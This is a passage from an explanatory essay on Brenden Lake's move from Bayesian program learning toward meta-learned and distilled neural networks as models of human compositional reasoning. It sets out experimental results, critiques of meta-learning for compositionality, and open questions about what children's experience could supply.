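Irie and Lake come closest to a retraction when they write that a lack of incentives and practice "has led researchers to underestimate the abilities" of neural networks. Lake himself doubted those abilities in 2016, but the sentence is about researchers in general.

The best evidence of a real change is *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, a preprint that Thomas Griffiths, Lake, Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Taylor Webb released in August 2025. They state that they contributed equally, so the paper's claims are the group's rather than Lake's in particular.

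Griffiths and colleagues take on an old argument for symbols in the mind. People combine ideas systematically, produce endless new sentences and learn quickly from little data. For a long time, only models with explicit symbols could do these things, so the mind seemed to need them too. Griffiths and colleagues reply that neural networks now do all three. As an example of producing new sentences, they cite a study of GPT-2, an early language model. The sentences it generated were generally grammatical, and about 67% of them had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training text shared.

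This reply removes a reason for believing in mental symbols, but it doesn't show that there are none, because two systems can behave alike for different reasons. Griffiths and colleagues accept this, and say that defending symbolic processes in the mind now requires new kinds of evidence, such as proof that networks produce these behaviors by implementing symbolic systems internally. They expect the truth to lie somewhere between that possibility and the view that symbols have no place in theories of thought.

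To reconcile the two traditions, Griffiths and colleagues use a distinction from David Marr, who studied vision. Marr separated three levels at which one can explain a system:

- The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be.
- The algorithmic level concerns the steps and representations the system uses to approximate that solution.
- The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps.

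Marr's example was bird flight. Aerodynamics explains why wings can produce lift, an account of feathers, muscles and bones explains how a particular animal flies, and neither explanation replaces the other.

Griffiths and colleagues propose that logic, grammars and programs belong mainly at the computational level, where they describe the problems people solve, while neural networks increasingly describe how people solve them. On this view, someone who learns a new letter may behave as if searching for the most probable drawing program, without having any such program in mind. Small departures from ideal behavior, such as mistakes with Lake and Baroni's colored circles, would come from the process that approximates the ideal.

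Lake's two phases would be compatible if BPL was only ever a description of the problem. Much of the 2015 work can be read that way, but some of the later argument cannot. In 2017, Lake and his co-authors wrote that to capture human compositionality fully, "a model must include explicit representations of objects, identity, and relations". That requirement is about what a learner has inside it, so it belongs to the algorithmic level. The 2025 paper no longer treats compositional behavior as sufficient evidence for such representations. This conflicts with the 2017 position, although Griffiths and colleagues do not present their proposal as a correction of Lake's earlier work.

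### From a Bayesian model to a network

The number game shows how a symbolic description and a neural process can fit together. A participant sees a few numbers from 1 to 100 produced by a hidden computer program and judges which others the program is likely to produce. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, most people would expect 20 but not 53. After seeing 60, 52, 57 and 55, they would expect 53 but not 20.

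Joshua Tenenbaum's classic Bayesian model of the game has 5,084 hypotheses. Some are mathematical, such as "even numbers" or "multiples of 6", and the rest are intervals, such as "50 to 60". If a hypothesis *h* contains |*h*| numbers, the model assumes that the program picks among them at random, so each number *x* in the set has the likelihood

P(*x* | *h*) = 1 / |*h*|

and a number outside the set has a likelihood of zero. This favors small sets. Suppose the examples are 66 and 78. There are 16 multiples of 6 up to 100 and 50 even numbers. The likelihood of the pair is (1/16)² for multiples of 6 and (1/50)² for even numbers, which favors multiples of 6 by about ten to one. With its prior included, the model gives multiples of 6 a probability of 0.53 and even numbers 0.05.

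The Bayesian model predicts whether the program will also produce another number by adding up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain that number. In their 2026 work on hybrid models, Lake and colleagues trained a transformer to make the same predictions without computing the sum. They call the method Bayesian distillation with Behavioral Tuning (BBT).

For the distillation step, they trained the network on 100,000 episodes. In each one, they sampled a hypothesis from the prior, sampled some example numbers from that hypothesis and had the network predict whether another number belonged to it. They never gave the network the hypothesis or any of the Bayesian model's probabilities. But if the answer is "yes" in 70% of the episodes with similar examples, the network predicts best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.7, the same probability the Bayesian model would assign. On new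 sets of numbers, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the Bayesian model's.

In the tuning step, Lake and colleagues trained the network on people's answers to 178 sets of numbers. They used another 26 sets to decide when to stop training and 51 for the final test. They compared the probability each model assigned to "yes" with the proportion of people who answered "yes". The typical error below is the root-mean-square difference between the two.

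| Model | Correlation with people | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on human answers only | 0.54 | 0.221 |
| Network after distillation only | 0.65 | 0.307 |
| Original Bayesian model | 0.66 | 0.302 |
| Bayesian model with its prior refitted to human answers | 0.67 | 0.301 |
| Bayesian model with prior and likelihoods refitted | 0.78 | 0.166 |
| Network after distillation and tuning (BBT) | 0.81 | 0.153 |

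BBT was the best on both measures, so distillation clearly helped. The network that skipped distillation had the lowest correlation with people, but its typical error was smaller than that of the original Bayesian model. It had probably learned roughly how often people say "yes" but less about which numbers they group together.

The refitted Bayesian model is an even more important comparison. Lake and colleagues fitted the probability of every hypothesis, and of every number within it, to the human answers, adjusting more than 500,000 values. Measured by log-likelihood, the refitted model achieved about four fifths of BBT's improvement over the original model. Most of the gain on the number game therefore came from fitting human answers flexibly, and a smaller part from using a transformer. The transformer still has a practical advantage, because most Bayesian models cannot be refitted this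 way.

In a second study, people learned which objects in a set were "wudsy", a made-up word for rules such as "the largest blue object in the set". Here the Bayesian starting point mattered more. The correlation with people's answers was 0.57 for the network trained only on human answers, 0.87 after distillation, and 0.88 after distillation and tuning. Tuning still improved the log-likelihood by 7,826 points, so it captured details of people's answers that barely affect the correlation. In a third study, which used a category-learning task from 1961, the tuned network also reproduced people's improvement with practice and the higher accuracy of younger adults.

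Lake and colleagues then looked for the rules that best described the tuned networks' answers. For 66 and 78, "even numbers" now had a weight of 0.46. "Ends in 6" also had some weight, although the Bayesian model had ruled it out because 78 does not end in 6. People who play the game seem to give weight to such partial matches. In the study of made-up words, the networks likewise moved toward simpler rules, such as "blue" in place of "the largest blue object". This analysis can only find rules that were in the original Bayesian model, so it could miss a new kind of rule or a process that does not use rules.

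BBT supports both readings of Lake's career. It starts with hypotheses and priors written by a researcher, as in his 2015 work, but its final predictions come from a neural network that need not follow them. Lake and colleagues place Bayesian models and neural networks at opposite ends of a spectrum, and use human data to determine how far the network moves from the Bayesian end toward the other. They want models that "do not fall neatly into traditional categories".

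### Probabilistic programs as teachers

Lake has also used probabilistic programs to train large language models. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), including Lake and Griffiths, wanted to improve how models draw uncertain conclusions from a few facts. In one kind of problem, an athlete wins most matches but loses one, and the model has to estimate the athlete's strength. Many estimates are possible, some more probable than others, so the model has no single correct answer to copy.

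Zhang and colleagues had a language model invent such scenarios and write a probabilistic program for each. Running the program gave a probability for every answer from 0 to 100. They then trained two smaller language models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2, to reproduce these probabilities *p*ₖ by minimizing

−Σ *p*ₖ log *q*ₖ

where *q*ₖ is the probability that the language model gives to answer *k*. This penalizes a model that is confident when the program is uncertain, as well as one that favors the wrong answer. Before training, Llama tended to favor particular numbers, such as multiples of ten. After training on more than 10,000 scenarios, its answers were much closer to those of the programs, even for patterns of evidence that it had not practiced.

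The main comparison is partly circular, because the same programs provided the correct answers for both training and testing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, did worse than untrained Llama on this measure, perhaps partly because it made different assumptions about the scenarios. Zhang and colleagues also tested the models against human judgments about sports and on other researchers' benchmarks. The trained models improved on these too, which is better evidence that they had learned something general.

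In BPL, the learner represented each concept as a program. In the 2026 work, one language model writes the programs and another is trained on their answers. The trained model does not need to run a program on a new problem. Lake still uses probabilistic programs to specify good inductive reasoning, but he no longer requires the learner to represent its knowledge as a program.

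## The main dispute: has the built-in structure gone, or moved into the training data?

The transformer that Lake and Baroni trained has no symbolic parts, but its training episodes come from grammars generated by a program they wrote. A critic can therefore accept every result of meta-learning for compositionality (MLC) and still object that the researchers supplied the structure, in the training data rather than the architecture.

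### What the researchers wrote

In the colored-circle task, each episode has its own small grammar. Four rules assign colors to words, and three more define functions. The generator sets each function's name, whether it takes one or two arguments, and whether each argument can be a whole phrase or only a single color word. The function's output is a random arrangement of its arguments, up to eight items long, so a function of *x* and *u* might produce *x u x u u*. A final rule, the same in every episode, joins the outputs of neighboring phrases from left to right.

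The generator serves much the same purpose as the fixed frame of Bayesian Program Learning (BPL). BPL's designers decided that characters consist of strokes joined by four kinds of relation, just as MLC's designers decided that instructions consist of color words and functions that rearrange their arguments.

The parallel can be made exact. Suppose a Bayesian learner used the generator as its prior. After seeing study examples *S*, it would give the answer *y* to a query *x* the probability

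P(*y* | *x*, *S*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *G*) P(*G* | *S*)

where the sum runs over all possible grammars *G*. Training on many correct episodes pushes a network toward these same predictions, which amounts to Bayesian distillation. Lake and colleagues adopted this reading in 2026. They treated the generator as a Bayesian prior, reused the 100,000 correct episodes from 2023, and described the earlier networks as having acquired compositional skills "through distillation".

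Lake and Baroni also added some structure to the training for COGS, the benchmark of English sentences. Their program occasionally replaced a common noun with a proper name and removed the article, so that "the cookie" could become "John". This guided the network toward using the two kinds of noun interchangeably. They acknowledge that this step uses "a minimal amount of semantic structure".

In MLC, the researchers' hypotheses about the task have moved into the training data, but the network learns its method of inference. It has to develop its own way of representing the study examples and drawing conclusions from them, and further training on human answers can move it away from the grammars. BPL's designers, by contrast, wrote the learner's internal representation and search procedure themselves, and BPL can never leave the vocabulary they gave it.

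### "Hand-designed" in 2023 and 2026

In 2023, Lake and Baroni wrote that their implementation of MLC works "without hand-designed internal representations or inductive biases". In 2026, Lake and colleagues wrote that the same work had "relied on hand-designed priors to reproduce the characteristic patterns of human behavior".

The 2023 phrase is about the network. It appears in a sentence about using common neural networks without symbolic machinery, followed by an explanation that the training specifies the desired behavior. The 2026 phrase is about the human-like mistakes that Lake and Baroni put into the training. For one query in five, their program replaced the correct answer using one of two methods, chosen by a coin flip. The first turned each word into one circle. The second applied the episode's rules but gave each two-argument function a 50% chance of swapping its arguments.

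The two statements are therefore compatible, but the 2023 one is easy to misread because it is true only of the untrained network. By the time the network receives a new task, it has strong inductive biases, which the researchers chose when they designed the training episodes. Later in the article, Lake and Baroni themselves attribute both the systematic behavior and the human biases to data rather than to the architecture.

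In the 2026 paper, Lake and colleagues say that their new method acquires the appropriate biases "without the need for hand engineering". This claim needs a similar qualification. The network learned human mistakes from answers they collected from 166 people on eight sets of rules. But it first learned to follow rules from the 2023 episodes, so the grammars behind its compositional skill are still hand-designed.

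The human data replaced the handwritten mistakes with mixed success:

| Source of answers | Share of errors that give each word one circle | Share of errors on the order-reversing function that keep the original order |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.4% | 23.3% |
| MLC, with handwritten mistakes | 56.3% | 13.8% |
| 2026 network before human data | 10.4% | 0% |
| 2026 network after human data | 44.4% | 7.0% |

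Tuning on human answers made both kinds of error more common. The tuned network matched people more closely than MLC did on one kind of error and less closely on the other.

### Two views of how to model the mind

In *Meta-learned models of cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) argue for a research program based on meta-learning. They point out that experts have traditionally designed models of the mind by hand, and that a Bayesian modeler has to commit to a particular prior and likelihood. A meta-learned model instead acquires its inductive biases by interacting repeatedly with an environment. They see this as compatible with the Bayesian tradition, because meta-learning can produce learning algorithms that are optimal by Bayesian standards.

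Their argument is strongest where nobody designed the environment. But in MLC, the environment is a program that researchers wrote, so choosing it amounts to choosing the prior.

Ong, Zhi-Xuan, Tenenbaum and Goodman argue for probabilistic programs in a 2024 commentary, *Probabilistic programming versus meta-learning as models of cognition*. Tenenbaum co-authored BPL, and Goodman worked with him on Bayesian models of how people learn logical rules, so both helped shape the tradition BPL belongs to.

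Lake still sees important advantages in that tradition. In 2026, he and his colleagues wrote that Bayesian models make it easy to test different ideas about what people know. A modeler can write the hypotheses as rules or as programs and see which version predicts behavior better, whereas traditional neural networks offer no similar way to swap representations. Bayesian models with rich priors can also learn from one or a few examples. But they have drawbacks. The assumptions a modeler writes down may be too simple, and exact predictions often require summing over far too many hypotheses.

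Writing the structure by hand is partly a virtue for a scientist, because others can read the assumptions and change them. Anyone can read MLC's generator too, but it is much harder to find out what a network has learned from the training episodes.

### Does the skill reach beyond the training episodes?

Lake and Baroni do not claim that MLC's networks can combine ideas on unfamiliar kinds of problem, which a general ability to combine ideas should allow. They write that MLC does not automatically handle forms of generalization it has not practiced, and it got every item wrong on tests of longer outputs and new sentence structures. The network also cannot produce a symbol missing from its output vocabulary.

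Lake and Baroni say that MLC can handle a query unlike any of the study examples in its episode, as long as the episode as a whole resembles the training episodes. For example, it can handle "skip twice" when the examples show only "skip" and "jump twice". If the episode itself is of a new kind, meta-learning alone will not help a standard network. Irie and Lake extend the point to other skills. A model that has practiced solving some problems in steps will probably not do so on very different problems, and they call making such high-level skills transfer an open challenge.

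In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) at the Technical University of Darmstadt found failures even on episodes of the familiar kind. The title refers to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks cannot explain why people who understand some thoughts can also understand related ones. The group ran one of Lake and Baroni's trained networks on Lake and Baroni's own test episodes and collected ten answers to each query. On the three episodes where it did worst, the network got 41%, 52% and 54% of the answers right.

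These scores are worst cases. They should probably also be compared with an expected score of about 80% rather than 100%, because the network's file name suggests it was the version trained to imitate human mistakes.

The type of error is more damaging. In the worst episode, one word means "repeat twice" and another means "repeat three times". Several study examples show what the word for three does. The word for two occurs in only one example, where a color followed by both words produces six circles. Anyone who knows the word for three can work out that the other word doubles, but the network repeatedly treated it as another word for three. The handwritten mistakes in its training do not explain this, because they either turn each word into one circle or swap a function's arguments.

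Woydt and colleagues also wrote new queries for another episode. The network grouped the words differently from the intended grammar, which could be a reasonable reading of an ambiguous language. But on one query with the same structure as the others, it switched to the intended grouping in six of ten answers. Woydt and colleagues consider such inconsistency worse than a consistent mistake, since a learner with one wrong assumption may still be reasoning systematically.

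They also question how new the test episodes were. If we ignore which words and colors are used, 179 of the 200 validation episodes have a combination of functions that also occurs in training. The network may have memorized common combinations and used the study examples only to match words to functions. One could check this by comparing its accuracy on those episodes with its accuracy on the other 21. However, Lake and Baroni's three best networks applied 26 unfamiliar rules almost perfectly, which suggests that memorization is not the whole explanation.

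*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of generalization, from a different kind of task. It applied MLC to colored shapes on a 10-by-10 grid. In each episode, an object's shape, color and the presence of a particular neighbor each signal a change, such as a move, a rotation or a reflection. For example, if L-shaped objects move down one cell and green objects flip over, a green L does both.

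The network sees 12 study examples, six with single changes and six with pairs. It then has to draw the result when all three signals occur together. Mondorf and colleagues reserved some combinations for the test. A network might train on moving, rotating and reflecting an object, and then have to move, rotate and extend one. On average over four ways of dividing the data, the network drew 86.7% of the test grids exactly right, and it scored 88.1% on a version with more varied changes. To see what this success depended on, Mondorf and colleagues also removed parts of the training:

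| Training | Test grids exactly right |
|---|---|
| Full method | 86.7% |
| No study examples of single changes | 75.3% |
| No practice at copying the study examples | 69.1% |
| No study examples of pairs | 21.0% |

The full method shows that MLC can work outside language and with combinations absent from its training queries. The low score without pairs shows how much the network relies on examples that combine two changes. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that going straight from single changes to three at once is simply harder. But a learner with a fully general ability to combine changes should depend less on seeing examples with two.

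Mondorf and colleagues also report that general-purpose language models solved less than 3% of these problems, but they tested models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now outdated. An 8-billion-parameter model that had won a 2024 competition on similar puzzles is a more useful comparison. It scored 78.2% after extra training on the study examples of the test problems, while the MLC network, with 5.7 million parameters, scored 78.3% on the same data.

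Researchers had again written the grammar, this time for pictures, and the results fit the boundary that Lake and Baroni described. The test combinations were new, but the kinds of change, the signals and the layout of the episodes were familiar.

One reply is that people may have similar limits. Russin, McGrath and colleagues (2024) develop the hypothesis in *Is human compositionality meta-learned?* that compositionality emerges from a learning algorithm that is itself learned. If this is true of people, their compositional skill would also depend on the range of problems they have practiced. Some of what Lake and Baroni report is consistent with this. They found that participants got about a fifth of the answers wrong, and they note that people need years of education to reason systematically in mathematics, logic and programming.

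The comparison is still uneven. The participants took an average of 23 minutes to learn the colored-circle language, presumably using skills they had acquired elsewhere, whereas MLC was trained on 100,000 episodes of almost the same task. Even if people have the same kind of limits, they can generalize much further before reaching them.

### What does the trained network compute?

Correct answers alone do not show how a network produces them. In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker knows the 20 words and a rule for combining them. Another has learned the meaning of each of the 100 sentences separately. Both understand the same sentences, but if they hear a new name with one predicate, only the first speaker can understand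 it with the other nine.

The "add jump" test applies Evans's idea to a network. MLC passes it, so the network must be doing more than recalling a simple list of memorized sentences. But a collection of narrower procedures could also pass, so the result does not show that the network has a general rule.

The answer matters for the old debate because Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program. They thought psychology would then still need the symbolic description, and the network would only explain how the brain carries it out. If MLC's networks turned out to contain such a system, that would support their account of thought, even though the system was learned. Woydt and colleagues conclude that researchers should either inspect a network's representations directly or test its behavior much more widely on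 unfamiliar problems.

Lake has begun to look inside such networks, publishing *Circuit explained: How does a transformer perform compositional generalization* with Tang and Jazayeri in 2026. A circuit is a group of a network's connected parts that together perform a task. Identifying one can show whether the network retrieves word meanings and rearranges them step by step or relies on some other regularity. But a circuit found in one small transformer would not show that people or large language models use the same mechanism.

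The 2026 work on hybrid models gives some evidence of what a distilled network represents. For the number game, Lake and colleagues recorded the activity inside the network for 1,600 sets of numbers and reduced it to two dimensions. Sets that fit the same kind of rule, such as multiples or powers, formed clusters, although nobody had given the network those labels. After the researchers tuned the network on human answers, the set of 66 and 78 moved from the region for multiples to the region for even numbers, which matches how people answer.

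These results don't establish that the network has learned the rules themselves. The main dimension largely tracked how likely the network was to answer "yes", with a correlation of 0.92 before tuning. Sets that fit the same rule also call for similar answers, so they could end up close together even if the network has no separate representation of the rule. To settle this, researchers would need to change the activity that seems to represent a rule and check whether the answers change as the rule predicts.

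### Could a child's experience supply the practice?

The objection about hand-designed episodes would be much weaker if ordinary experience could replace them. Lake and Baroni accept that children do not practice on thousands of artificial grammars, and call their specific procedure "not developmentally plausible", but they defend the broader idea that people improve their compositional skills through incentive and practice. Children become better at learning words with age, and preschoolers seem able to combine the effects of two visual changes in a way that infants cannot.

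This evidence is only suggestive, because maturation could produce the same improvement. It is also uncertain when the ability appears. Mondorf and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Isabelle Dautriche and Emmanuel Chemla, who report evidence of compositional abilities in one-year-olds. If the ability appears that early, children have had less time to practice, though a one-year-old has had a good deal of experience.

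Irie and Lake suggest that children might get this practice because they often need to understand a new word in another sentence soon after hearing it. This rewards learning the word quickly and combining it with familiar ones. Ordinary text gives language models similar practice, but they train on trillions of words, while children learn a language from millions. Irie and Lake add that text may still provide too little practice with rare combinations. Language models therefore show that much of this skill can be learned from data that wasn't designed to teach it, but not that the amount a child gets is enough.

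Lake's lab has studied more realistic experience by training networks on video from cameras worn by children. Two examples from 2024 are Orhan and Lake's *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* and Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake's *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. The first concerns vision, and the second concerns connecting words with what they refer to. Compositional skill could build on both abilities, but learning them from a child's recordings would not by itself show that the recordings also teach a network to combine words systematically.

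*Rapid word learning through meta in-context learning*, a 2025 paper by Wang, Jiang, Linzen and Lake, applies meta-learning to word learning, one of the skills children need. But in their review that year, Irie and Lake wrote that they knew of no successful meta-learning model trained on episodes that match children's environments in both content and amount. They called training such a model a crucial step in judging whether meta-learning can explain development.

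In 2026, Lake and colleagues proposed a developmental model that would start with "innate ingredients and inductive biases" and then learn from experience. Researchers could distill plausible innate structure into a network, then train it further on video from children's head-mounted cameras. Lake and colleagues stressed that their own two-step method is not a theory of childhood, since children do not begin with a nearly ideal Bayesian solution and then adjust it to adult answers.

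This proposal gives built-in structure a definite role again, though a smaller one than in BPL. Researchers would still have to decide what infants start with and build it into the first step's data. They could vary that starting point, or leave it out, and measure how much of the adult ability the same recordings produce. No MLC experiment has yet made that comparison, because MLC's episodes supply the structure and the practice together.
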